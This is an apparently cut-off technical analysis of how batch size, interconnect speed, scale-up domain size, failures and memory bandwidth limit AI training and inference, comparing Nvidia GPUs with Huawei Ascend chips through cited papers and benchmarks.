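A training step would make the most progress with a perfectly accurate gradient. A batch of the critical size achieves half of that progress, and a batch twice that size achieves two thirds. Doubling the batch from the critical size therefore saves a quarter of the steps but requires 50% more arithmetic. A developer who keeps a huge cluster busy by enlarging the batch can have excellent utilisation and still waste much of the compute.

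Newer research has found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. According to *Power Lines* (2025), it grows as a power law in D, which now stands for the number of training tokens. An earlier experiment with a 302-million-parameter model estimated it at 22.91 × D^0.47. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also found that how well a model can use big batches depends on the number of training tokens and barely on the model's size. The critical batch size also rises during the run, according to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), so a very large cluster is hardest to use well at the beginning.

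In the example of 10^27 operations, the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives a model with 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, if it has no experts. The formula from the small model then gives a critical batch of about 67 million tokens, or 8,200 pieces of 8,192 tokens. Suppose that each copy of the model takes 512 chips, in 16 pipeline stages of 32 chips:

| | GB200 | Ascend 910C |
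|---|---|---|
| Chips | 116,000 | 371,000 |
| Copies of the model | 226 | 725 |
| Microbatches per copy and step | 36 | 11 |
| Idle time with a simple pipeline schedule | 29% | 58% |

The idle share is (S − 1) ÷ (S − 1 + m), where S is the number of stages and m is the number of microbatches. Developers have better schedules. One that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe removes the idle time completely but needs at least 2S − 1 microbatches, which is 31 here. The GB200 cluster has enough microbatches for this schedule, but the Ascend cluster does not.

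This result is sensitive to the estimate of the critical batch size, which comes from a model about 10,000 times smaller. Epoch AI extrapolated from newer measurements and estimated a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run with 2,000 trillion training tokens. If the critical size grows with the square root of the data, this estimate implies about 190 million tokens in this example. Each copy on the Ascend cluster would then get 31 microbatches, which is just enough. For comparison, the largest batch DeepSeek used for its V3 model was 63 million tokens.

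### Finer splits and fixed delays

If the batch is too small for 725 copies, the developer can keep 226 copies and spread each over about 1,600 Ascends, with 102 chips in each pipeline stage instead of 32. A stage of that size fits in a 384-chip CloudMatrix domain but would not fit in an NVL72 rack.

Finer splits leave each chip with smaller multiplications, which may not keep its arithmetic units busy. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* that AMD's MI300X chip reached its top speed only in multiplications of about 200 billion operations or more. In Falcon-180B, one of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's examples, each chip did about 310 billion operations per multiplication. Splitting those 3.2 times more finely would leave 97 billion, which is below that threshold. A slower chip has fewer arithmetic units to fill, so the threshold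 should be lower for an Ascend, which would offset part of the loss.

The delays also grow. Xu and colleagues describe the time for an exchange between chips like this:

**time ≈ number of rounds × delay per round + data sent ÷ bandwidth**

Faster links shorten the time spent sending data, but not the fixed delay in each round of communication. If the chips pass their data around a ring, an all-reduce among 32 chips takes 62 rounds and one among 102 chips takes 202. At a microsecond per round, the delay rises from about 0.06 to 0.2 milliseconds. A single multiplication in the large training runs of 2024 took between 1 and 10 milliseconds, so the added delay is a minor problem. Networks that connect the chips more directly also need fewer rounds.

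*AERIS* (2025) reports an experiment in training a weather model that kept the batch at 140 samples but split the work on each sample across four times as many chips. Training became only 2.4 times as fast, because each chip had too little data to keep it busy and combining the gradients took a larger share of the time. The numbers would be different for a language model, but keeping the batch the same isolates the loss of efficiency from finer splitting well.

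Bai and colleagues got a much better result for small chips in a simulation with fast links between dies. They fixed the cluster's total compute and cut each logic die to half or a quarter of an H100's performance. Throughput hardly fell, and the cluster with the smallest dies cost about 23% less. The dies sat together in large packages, with links far faster than any between separate chips. In the same simulation, ordinary H100 clusters gained much less from extra chips once they had reached a few thousand.

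### How large a run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these effects in a model that searches for the best way to divide a three-month training run. They looked for the point at which utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Their results for three generations of Nvidia chips, in servers of eight, were:

| Chip | Arithmetic per server (petaFLOP/s) | Network per server (TB/s) | Largest efficient run, no experts | Largest efficient run, with experts |
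|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1.0 | 0.05 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 (2020) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 (2022) | 7.9 | 0.4 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

The A100 could support a larger training run than the H100, even though it is only about a third as fast. Nvidia tripled arithmetic speed between the two chips but only doubled network speed, so the H100 is idle for more of the time while data moves between chips. The limit on run size depends more on the ratio of arithmetic speed to network speed than on the speed of the chip. The V100 does badly because its network was slow even relative to its low arithmetic speed.

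Fixed delays set another limit, which for a model without experts is:

**largest efficient run = 1/960 × (batch size ÷ layers × training time ÷ delay)²**

The formula does not include chip speed. For a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, it gives a limit of about 3 × 10^30 operations, counting one multiplication and one addition together as one operation. Beyond roughly 2 × 10^31 operations, no number of chips could finish a run in three months, because the steps and layers must run in sequence. A cluster of weak chips reaches these limits at the same total compute as a cluster of strong ones, unless its larger network causes longer delays.

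The example run of 10^27 operations is a twentieth of the H100's limit. An Ascend 910C is slightly slower at arithmetic than an H100 but belongs to a much larger domain, so data movement alone should not prevent a well-programmed Ascend cluster from completing such a run.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated these limits in 2024, and the results depend heavily on batch size. They assumed that the useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute. Newer work suggests that it grows with the square root of the training data, which is roughly the fourth root of compute. DeepSeek's researchers had reported something close to the cube root, which raised the limit for H100s from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33. The true limit is probably between those two figures, well above today's runs.

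Larger scale-up domains also help. In the same model, connecting all the H100s at the speed of the links inside a server raised the limit twentyfold, to 4 × 10^29. Cutting every delay to a tenth without faster links raised it only about fivefold.

### Can slow links stop a model from learning?

Slow links delay synchronous training but don't keep it from converging, because each copy of the model waits for the averaged gradient before starting the next step. If the links are ten times slower, the copies wait longer and then make the same update, apart from rounding. Corvino's claim in ChinaTalk that slow links can keep a run from converging therefore does not hold for synchronous training.

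To estimate how widely developers could spread a training run, Epoch AI modelled 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, training a 72-trillion-parameter model with 5 × 10^28 operations. Each site would process its part of a batch in about 4.8 seconds and then exchange gradients with the others. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover the distance. With enough fibre, each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, and all the exchanges together would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The design is hypothetical, but Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data-centre buildings in the same way, and Nvidia has tested the method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

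In asynchronous training, chips carry on without waiting for each other, so updates can arrive "late or out of step", as Corvino feared. Some chips calculate gradients from parameters that others have already changed, and these stale gradients can push the model in the wrong direction. Developers choose such methods when their links are very slow. *Agora* (2026), for example, describes a system for pre-training over the internet that averages the parameters in the background while the chips keep working. Its developers call the slow connections the main obstacle to competitive throughput.

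Slow links can therefore lead a developer to use riskier methods, or make synchronous training too slow to be worthwhile. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters in under a second. According to its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, the largest models companies had trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4.

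### Experiments with slower networks and fewer chips

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FCDP*, measured how much time slow links cost. They trained a 10-billion-parameter model on servers with eight chips each. They used a form of data parallelism in which each chip stores only a slice of the model and has to fetch the rest, layer by layer, twice in every step. The table gives the throughput in samples per second:

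| Network between servers | 16 chips | 32 chips | Gain from doubling the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, 100 gigabits per second, with direct access to memory | 14.1 | 23.2 | 1.65 times |
| The same InfiniBand speed, with ordinary internet protocols | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1.78 times |
| Ethernet, 10 gigabits per second | 2.4 | 4.6 | 1.92 times |

With the slowest network, 32 chips did a third as much work as 16 chips with the fastest. Adding chips still helped, and slightly more on the slow networks, because each new server came with its own network connection. These clusters were far too small to reach the limit on batch size, which would eventually end this pattern.

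The first two rows show that hardware is not always the reason a cluster is slow. The network had the same nominal speed in both, but the way the software used it made a more than threefold difference. Park and colleagues then changed the software to keep a spare copy of the parameters in each server's main memory. This halved the fetching between servers and raised throughput by up to 41% when they trained all the parameters.

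*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared a cluster of 32 H200s with one of 64 H100s. Both chips have a peak of about 1 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, but an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80. The two clusters therefore had similar total memory, while the H100 cluster had twice the peak arithmetic throughput. Each server held eight chips, so the H200s filled four servers and the H100s filled eight.

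The H100 cluster had twice the total compute of the 32 H200s and was generally faster on Llama 3 70B and the smaller of two Mixtral models, which are limited mainly by arithmetic. Its lead shrank on GPT-3 175B and the larger Mixtral, which need more communication. With some layouts, the H200s matched or beat it because they could keep more of the traffic inside a server.

This is good evidence that total FLOP/s can be misleading, but it doesn't compare slow chips with fast ones, because arithmetic performance per chip was the same. The servers also had 100-gigabit connections, while the AMD cluster that Anthony and colleagues used had a 400-gigabit connection for every chip. The H100s would probably have done better with a faster network.

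The H200s' efficiency also depended on the layout. On the larger Mixtral model, Go and colleagues saved memory by recalculating some activations instead of storing them. This made room for a layout that kept all expert traffic inside the servers. Despite the extra arithmetic, training was more than twice as efficient as with the best layout that stored the activations.

### Failures and slow chips

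A synchronous run stops when any chip it depends on stops. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (Yoshizawa, 2026) cites figures showing that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, 35 of them due to network switches and cables. The run used about 16,000 H100s and was interrupted every 3.1 hours on average. With about 50,000 equally reliable chips, it would be interrupted about once an hour.

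At the same rate per chip, the run of 10^27 operations would be interrupted every 26 minutes on 116,000 GB200s and every 8 minutes on 371,000 Ascends. Each time, the developer has to replace or bypass the faulty part, load the last saved version of the model and repeat the work done since then. If this took only three minutes, the GB200 cluster would lose about 10% of its time and the Ascend cluster about 27%. Utilisation would fall from 40% to 36% on the GB200s and 29% on the Ascends.

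These figures assume that failure rates have not improved since 2024 and that every failure stops the whole cluster. Software that lets the unaffected copies of the model continue training would reduce the loss on both clusters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their model and thought that developers could probably manage them even with a million chips or more. But a developer with weaker chips has to solve the problem at a lower total compute, where a rival with stronger chips can still rely on simple restarts.

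Huawei's optical links make this more urgent. At the failure rate Liao and colleagues assumed, a single CloudMatrix would lose an optical link about every 13 hours. The example needs 966 such systems, so a link would fail somewhere in the cluster every 48 seconds. The run could progress only if the network routed data around nearly all of these failures without stopping the job.

A chip that is merely slow also holds up all the others. During Go and colleagues' experiments, a power failure in one server made its chips more than four times slower and disrupted the entire training pipeline. If each chip had a one-in-a-million chance of being slow in any given step, about 11% of steps would be slow with 116,000 chips and 31% with 371,000. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice, where jobs speed up well on a few servers but then level off, and the time per step becomes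 erratic. Peak bandwidth alone does not explain this pattern, so faster links may not fix it.

### Training runs on weaker and less familiar chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed, but the links between chips inside a server are less than half as fast. As Xu and colleagues describe, DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism, but divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. V3 became one of the best open models of its time. However, the run took roughly 300 times less compute than the 10^27 example, so its problems with batch size and failures were much milder.

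In 2025 Huawei's Pangu team reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of the company's own Ascend chips. The team raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30% by reworking the software and the layout, which got almost 60% more useful work out of the same chips. The run shows that Ascends can train a very large model, but it used little more than 1% of the 495,000 chips that the 10^27 run would need at the same utilisation.

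DeepSeek had less success with Ascends. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links and worse software. Better software would fix only the last of these problems, and the newspaper gave no measurements of how much each contributed. Huawei's success with Pangu suggests that expertise was part of the problem, since its engineers know the chips and can change the software at every level.

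Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, released the image generator GLM-Image in January 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips. This is evidence that companies other than Huawei can now complete a training run on them, though training an image generator is a much smaller job than training a frontier language model.

The software problem is easier to isolate on AMD's chips, because an MI300X has a higher 16-bit peak than an H100. Anthony and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Zyphra, used these chips and AMD's own networking to pre-train ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters. They had to find which sizes of matrix multiplication ran fastest, write some of the basic routines themselves and shape the model to suit the chip. They concluded that AMD's platform was mature enough for competitive large-scale pre-training, although the model was small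 and some of the authors were AMD employees.

Some of the work came from a difference in hardware. In an Nvidia server, a switch gives each chip its full link speed even when it communicates with only one other chip. In the AMD server, each pair of chips has its own link of 64 gigabytes per second, so a chip reaches about 450 gigabytes per second only when it communicates with all seven others at once. Most training software is written for servers with a switch. The ZAYA1 team therefore started from the rule that any method of splitting the training should use all eight chips in a server or not be used at all.

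## Serving a model to many users

A company that serves a model can divide its chips much more freely than one that trains a model. Each request is a separate job, so the company can run copies of the model on separate groups of chips that never wait for each other. Twice as many groups can serve twice as many users. Huang's argument from quantity is strongest here, but adding groups doesn't make any single answer arrive faster. Response speed and the number of users each chip can handle depend on what happens inside a group.

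### Why prefill and decode have different limits

For every token, a model uses each of its active parameters in one multiplication and one addition. An 8-bit parameter is one byte, so a chip processing a single token does two operations for each byte it reads. A B200 can do about 560 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read a byte. When it is generating an answer for one user, its arithmetic units are therefore busy less than 0.4% of the time and are otherwise idle while data arrives from memory.

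Prefill doesn't have this problem. If the prompt has 4,000 tokens, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it 4,000 times, which works out to 8,000 operations per byte. The arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so FLOP/s limit the speed. Decode can't reuse parameters this way for a single user because each new token depends on the one before it.

The remedy is batching, in which the chips generate the next token for many users in the same pass. They read the parameters once for the whole batch, so at least in a model without experts, serving 100 users requires reading hardly more parameters than serving one. On these figures, a B200 could serve about 280 users at once before arithmetic became the limit.

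In practice, each user's output slows down well before that. The model stores data about every earlier token in a conversation, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Each user has a separate cache, so the chips have to store and read 100 caches for 100 users.

Zuo and colleagues measured the trade-off on Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on prompts of 4,096 tokens, and set three different limits on the time per token:

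| Users per chip | Time per token (ms) | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Output per chip (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 49.4 | 20 | 1,943 |
| 24 | 24.6 | 41 | 974 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 67 | 538 |

The fastest setting gives each user more than three times the speed of the slowest, but the chip produces 72% fewer tokens per second. Shorter contexts greatly increase throughput. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, a chip could serve 128 users within the 50-millisecond limit and produced 2,733 tokens per second.

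Nvidia's chips have the same trade-off. In SemiAnalysis's tests with MiniMax's M2.5/M2.7 models, which have about 230 billion parameters, the throughput of a GB300 in a 72-chip rack fell from 16,544 to 8,079 tokens per second when the speed per user rose from 62 to 101. Output per chip therefore means little without the speed per user. Industry experts told IFP that commercial services normally run frontier mixture-of-experts models at between 70 and the 200s, well above the 20 tokens per second at which the Ascends did best.

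### A lower bound on decode time

A simple formula gives the shortest possible time for one pass of decode:

**time per token ≥ bytes read per token ÷ (number of chips sharing the weights × memory bandwidth) + communication delay**

Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters, stored at 8 bits each, serves a single user. The chips must read 40 gigabytes of parameters for each token. One Ascend 910C, at 3.2 TB/s, needs 12.5 milliseconds, and one B200, at 8 TB/s, needs 5 milliseconds. If eight 910Cs each hold an eighth of the parameters and read their shares at the same time, they need about 1.6 milliseconds plus the delay from passing data between chips.

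To see how much the delay matters, assume that the model has 60 layers, that the chips exchange results twice per layer, and that each exchange takes 10 microseconds. That adds 1.2 milliseconds per token, however many chips there are:

| Chips | Reading the weights (ms) | With delay (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 910C | 12.5 | 12.5 | 80 |
| One B200 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 200 |
| Eight 910Cs | 1.6 | 2.8 | 360 |
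| Eight B200s | 0.6 | 1.8 | 550 |
| Twenty 910Cs | 0.6 | 1.8 | 550 |
| Sixty-four 910Cs | 0.2 | 1.4 | 720 |

Twenty 910Cs have the same total memory bandwidth as eight B200s and are just as fast in this example. Using 64 instead of 20 raises the speed by only about 30%, because 64 chips spend most of their time exchanging data. In reality, the delay would also grow somewhat with the number of chips.

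The example leaves out several factors that matter in a real service, starting with whether the weights fit in memory. A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters may have 700 billion in total, and the chips have to store all of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, a 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and a B200 has 192. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model needs at least six 910Cs or four B200s just to store its weights, so the single-chip rows apply only to a model without experts.

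The chips must also read the user's stored context. If it takes 70 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds 7 gigabytes to the 40 gigabytes of active weights. That is a small increase for one user, but 64 such users would together have 448 gigabytes of stored context, far more than the active weights.

Larger batches also use more experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. If each token's experts were chosen at random, a batch of eight tokens would need about 57 experts, seven times as many as one token. A batch of 64 would need about 222, and one of 128 almost all of them. Small batches therefore save very little reading in a mixture-of-experts model. The savings come once the batch is large enough to use every expert, so that further tokens share them.

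A strong reason to serve mixture-of-experts models on large domains is that more users can share the experts. Zuo and colleagues ran decode on 160 chips with two dies each and placed one expert on each die. With 96 users per chip, 15,360 users shared the experts, and each expert processed more than 400 tokens per pass. A group of eight chips would have to hold 32 experts on each chip and could serve only a fraction as many users.

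Multi-token prediction, a common technique, partly gets around the bound. A small extra part of the model guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess during its next pass. If 70% of the guesses are right, a pass yields 1.7 tokens on average. In Zuo and colleagues' test with 96 users per chip, the technique made each layer take 44% longer, so the net gain in tokens per second was roughly 18%.

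### Huang and Corvino on slow memory

The formula mostly supports Huang's claim that Huawei can make up for slow memory by linking chips together. The network only has to carry the intermediate results, so it matters less that no network is as fast as HBM, which was Corvino's objection.

Those results are small. DeepSeek V4 Pro represents each token as 7,168 numbers (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*), which take up 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Over 120 exchanges, that comes to less than 2 megabytes per token, while each of the eight chips in the example reads 5 gigabytes from its own memory. A network a thousand times slower than HBM could still keep up with this traffic. The delay in starting each exchange is harder to get rid of, because more bandwidth doesn't shorten it.

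Zuo and colleagues measured how long it takes to send a batch of tokens to their experts and collect the results, with 128 tokens per participant:

| Participants | CloudMatrix 384 (microseconds) | Nvidia H800s (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 234 | 481 |
| 64 | 291 | 539 |
| 256 | 301 | 554 |

A participant is a single die in the CloudMatrix and a whole chip in the H800 cluster. Spreading the experts over 32 times as many dies lengthened the exchange by only 29%. For this job at least, Huawei's network does what Huang said it would. But with 256 dies, the software sent tokens out at only 54 gigabytes per second, roughly a quarter of what the links can carry. Zuo and colleagues called this a bottleneck they still had to fix.

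Corvino's objection applies better to chips in small domains. A large mixture-of-experts model on H200s, which come in groups of eight, may have to send tokens over the slower scale-out network at every expert layer. Even with good links, communication can take much of the time. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that a new program that overlaps communication with arithmetic could in theory make the expert layers of one V4 model 1.92 times as fast. Shan and colleagues infer that a simple program spends close to half its time moving tokens.

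Using 2.5 Ascend 910Cs in place of each B200 can make up for the 910C's slower memory, as long as the links between the chips have short delays. This works much less well for giving a single user the highest possible speed, because fixed delays then take up most of the time.

### Nvidia's 30-fold claim

Nvidia has advertised that a GB200 is 30 times as good at inference as an H200, but IFP found that this figure compares the GB200's best case with the H200's worst case. If the figure held for most workloads, a developer with older chips would have almost no chance of catching up by buying more of them.

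Nvidia compared the GB200 running in FP4 with the H200 running in FP8. The GB200 does 10 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 5 in FP8. Because developers were not yet using FP4 at scale, IFP halved Nvidia's claimed gain.

Networking accounts for another factor of 3.5. The test ran a large mixture-of-experts model on up to 64 chips and required fast responses. Nvidia reported that the H200s' utilisation fell by this factor as the cluster grew beyond a single group of eight chips, while the GB200s could communicate within their 72-chip rack. IFP removed this factor because Hopper chips could in principle be connected in much larger groups.

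Finally, the claim compares performance chip for chip, but a GB200 costs more, so IFP divided by 2.5 to account for price. The three factors multiply to 17.5, which leaves the GB200 with a lead of about 1.7 times in inference per dollar.

The 1.7 figure is too favourable to the H200 for many buyers. The networking factor disappears only if someone can build the larger Hopper domain, and IFP notes that Nvidia now markets the necessary switch only for groups of eight. Experts told IFP that without such a domain, an H200 does 2.5 to 5 times worse per dollar on a typical large mixture-of-experts model at commercial speeds. The penalty vanishes at very low speeds. The lead in Nvidia's own figures fell from 30 to 5 when each user received only four tokens per second, and dividing 5 by the factors for format and price leaves the two chips equal per dollar.

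The price factor is also open to question. In IFP's cloud rental figures, a server with eight B200s costs $35.40 an hour and one with eight H200s costs $22.58, a ratio of only 1.6, which would leave a lead of about 2.7. A GB200 rack may well cost more per chip than a B200 server, so the right figure could lie in between.

Price also matters less to buyers who have money but can't get enough chips, as is the case for most Chinese developers, so the relevant comparison for them is per chip. Leaving out the price factor turns 1.7 into about 4.3, which happens to be the lead Nvidia measured for a B200 over an H200 in FP8 at 20 tokens per second per user, without a large domain. A lead of 4.3 puts a developer with H200s at a serious disadvantage, but the developer could make up for it with more chips, which would be much harder with a lead of 30.

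### Independent tests of Nvidia's chips

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes as a continuous series of tests across hundreds of chips. The benchmark plots throughput per chip against speed per user, so readers can compare the throughput of different chips at the same speed per user.

On MiniMax's 230-billion-parameter model, SemiAnalysis compared an H200 with a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at three speeds:

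| Speed per user | H200, cost per million tokens | GB300, cost per million tokens | H200's extra cost | GB300's lead in tokens per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.120 | $0.060 | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Middle | $0.156 | $0.088 | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Highest | $0.213 | $0.174 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

These results are close to IFP's 1.7, although the GB300 is a newer chip than the GB200 and the costs are from July 2026. Here the H200 does better as speed rises, whereas in Nvidia's test it did worse. Model size is a likely reason. A model with 230 billion parameters fits easily in the memory of eight H200s, so its tokens never need to leave the server. Fixed delays also take up more of the time on both kinds of chip as batches get smaller.

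The H200 does worse on bigger models. SemiAnalysis found that a B200 delivered up to 2.95 times the H200's performance per dollar when serving Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which come from the Chinese developer Moonshot and have about a trillion parameters. It also found that Hopper chips struggled to serve the newer Kimi K3 at all. For such a model, buying more H200s is not a simple substitute for newer chips, because the owner has to spread one copy of the model over several servers.

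Large domains help in a similar way. At the same speed per user, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack had 21–25% higher throughput than a B300 in a group of eight on the 230-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. When it came out in April 2026, Shan and colleagues got up to five times as much throughput from each GB200 in a rack as from a B200, at low speeds per user. Some of that difference came from software, since the rack also ran prefill and decode on separate chips. Still, it makes sense that larger models gain more from large domains, because the rack keeps all the traffic between experts on fast links and lets more chips share the work of reading the weights.

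The tests also support the idea that memory bandwidth limits decode speed. A GB300 does FP4 arithmetic 50% faster than a GB200 but has the same memory bandwidth. On the MiniMax model, SemiAnalysis found the GB300 only 5% ahead at 48 tokens per second per user and level with the GB200 at 65. This is good evidence only if the test used FP4, because the two chips have equal arithmetic speed in FP8.

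Benchmarks of how fast chips run a new model go out of date within weeks. On the day V4 Pro was released, AMD's MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens per second. Within 26 days, new software had raised the chip's throughput on the model more than a hundredfold.

### CloudMatrix-Infer on the Ascend 910C

Most of the detailed results for Huawei's chips come from companies that make or use them. The fullest account is still Zuo and colleagues' test of CloudMatrix-Infer, the serving software that Huawei built with the Chinese company SiliconFlow. They used 256 chips of a CloudMatrix 384, 96 for prefill and 160 for decode, and compared the results with published figures for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's Hopper chips:

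| System | Time per token (ms) | Users per chip | Decode output per chip (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix-Infer | 49.4 | 96 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang software | about 55.6 | 128 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | about 50.2 | 128 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | about 50.0 | Not given | 1,850 |

All four systems served the same model at roughly the same speed per user, with contexts of 4,000 to 5,000 tokens. In this comparison, a 910C did 84% to 105% as much work as a Hopper chip. In prefill, under ordinary conditions, it processed 5,655 tokens per second, compared with 6,288 for an H100.

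Zuo and colleagues instead emphasise output per unit of peak arithmetic, on which the Ascend 910C ranks first. This measure favours chips with slow arithmetic, because decode leaves much of the arithmetic unused. Dividing output by memory bandwidth would be fairer, and on that measure the 910C produces about 6% less than the H100.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The Nvidia figures come from other people's tests, with different software and batch sizes. The Ascends calculated in 8-bit integers because they have no native FP8, though the model's scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of the guesses in multi-token prediction would be right, and they did not compare the Ascend with Nvidia chips at higher speeds. At 67 tokens per second per user, close to the lower end of IFP's commercial range, the Ascend's output fell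 to 538 tokens per second. We can't infer from a larger domain alone how an H100 would have done at that speed.

Even so, the 910C's serving performance in the test was roughly what its specifications suggest. Many large training runs on Huawei chips have gone much worse. Faults disrupt serving less than training, because a fault in one group of chips doesn't stop the others.

### The Ascend 950DT against the B200

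DeepSeek later published performance charts for the Ascend 950DT and the B200. Both ran the same model on 64 chips, with contexts of about 130,000 tokens and the same assumptions about guessed tokens. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, published on a Chinese technology site, gives values that a columnist read off those charts. With eight users per chip, the Ascend produced 93% as much as the B200. With 64 users it produced 47%, and with 256 it produced 36%.

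The column concludes that the gap between the chips depends on how many people use them at once. But these comparisons hold the number of users equal and let their speeds differ. With 64 users per chip, each user of the Ascend received about 131 tokens per second and each user of the B200 about 280. If we hold the speed equal instead, and interpolate between the columnist's readings for the B200, the gap hardly changes:

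| Speed per user (tokens/s) | 950DT output per chip | B200 output per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 | 2,700 | about 8,400 | 32% |
| 294 | 4,700 | about 15,800 | 30% |
| 213 | 6,800 | about 22,100 | 31% |
| 131 | 8,400 | about 26,500 | 32% |

At the highest speed, an Ascend 950DT can serve eight users and a B200 about 25. The 93% result came from giving the B200 a third of the users it could have served. A company replacing B200s with 950DTs would need a little over three times as many chips to keep the same speed for its users.

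That ratio lies between the B200's twofold advantage in memory bandwidth and its 5.6-fold advantage in peak FP8 arithmetic, by the column's figures. In prefill, where arithmetic should matter most, the Ascend produced about 37% of the B200's output, although its peak arithmetic is only 18% of the B200's. The columnist reasonably infers that the B200 was not using all of its arithmetic units.

The speeds in the table are realistic. DeepSeek reported that its V4.1 Flash model wrote about 138 tokens per second for real users on Ascend 950s (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*). The average request had about 98,000 tokens of input. Half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, compared with 205 on a rival system that DeepSeek did not name. Users would hardly notice the difference, so the weaker chip mostly affects the operator,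 who needs more chips.

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* gives a similar ratio for Nvidia's newer B300. It estimates that one B300 has the inference capacity of roughly three to five Ascends, based on a model of DeepSeek's fleet and on InferenceX results. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues said they would test Huawei's chips against the H200 and B200 on the same benchmark, which would be better evidence than readings from a chart.

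### MiniMax M4

In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax made a much stronger claim for the Ascend 950DT. The company's new model, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax says that at 100 tokens per second per user, M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has half the memory capacity and 13% of the compute. Each 950DT generated 1,589 tokens per second in decode, according to 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026). At 100 tokens per second each, that is about 16 users per chip.

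MiniMax held the speed per user equal, which is the most important condition, but it compared its own test of M4 with SemiAnalysis's figures for Kimi, a different model. A model that reads less data per token will produce more tokens on any chip, so the result can't show that a 950DT is as good as a GB300. The 13% figure also makes the result look more surprising than it is, because it counts the GB300's FP4 arithmetic. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth, and the Ascend has half as much as the GB300. *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (Downing, 2026) was more cautious than some coverage, describing a match with rival models and not repeating the claim of a threefold lead.

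The DeepSeek charts allow a rough guess at how much of the result comes from the model. If M4 also ran three times as fast on a Blackwell chip as on a 950DT, it would produce about nine times as much on a GB300 as Kimi K3.1 does. Nearly all of MiniMax's advantage would then come from M4's design.

That design is a direct response to weak memory. For each new token, M4's attention mechanism selects small blocks of the stored context and skips the rest. MiniMax's founder Yan Junjie said that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). MiniMax says that the stored context takes a quarter as much memory as in the previous version, and that decode is eight times as fast.

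M4 also keeps most of the stored context on solid-state drives, which are far cheaper than HBM but far slower. Only the indexes and the most frequently used blocks stay in HBM. The software predicts which blocks a layer will need and loads them while the chip is still computing the previous layer, so if the predictions are good, the chip doesn't have to wait for the drives.

A developer with weaker chips can therefore gain a good deal by changing the model as well as by adding chips. Owners of better chips can adopt the same methods, so this doesn't give the developer a lasting advantage over them. Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the main constraint in building it.

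### A prefill chip and a decode chip

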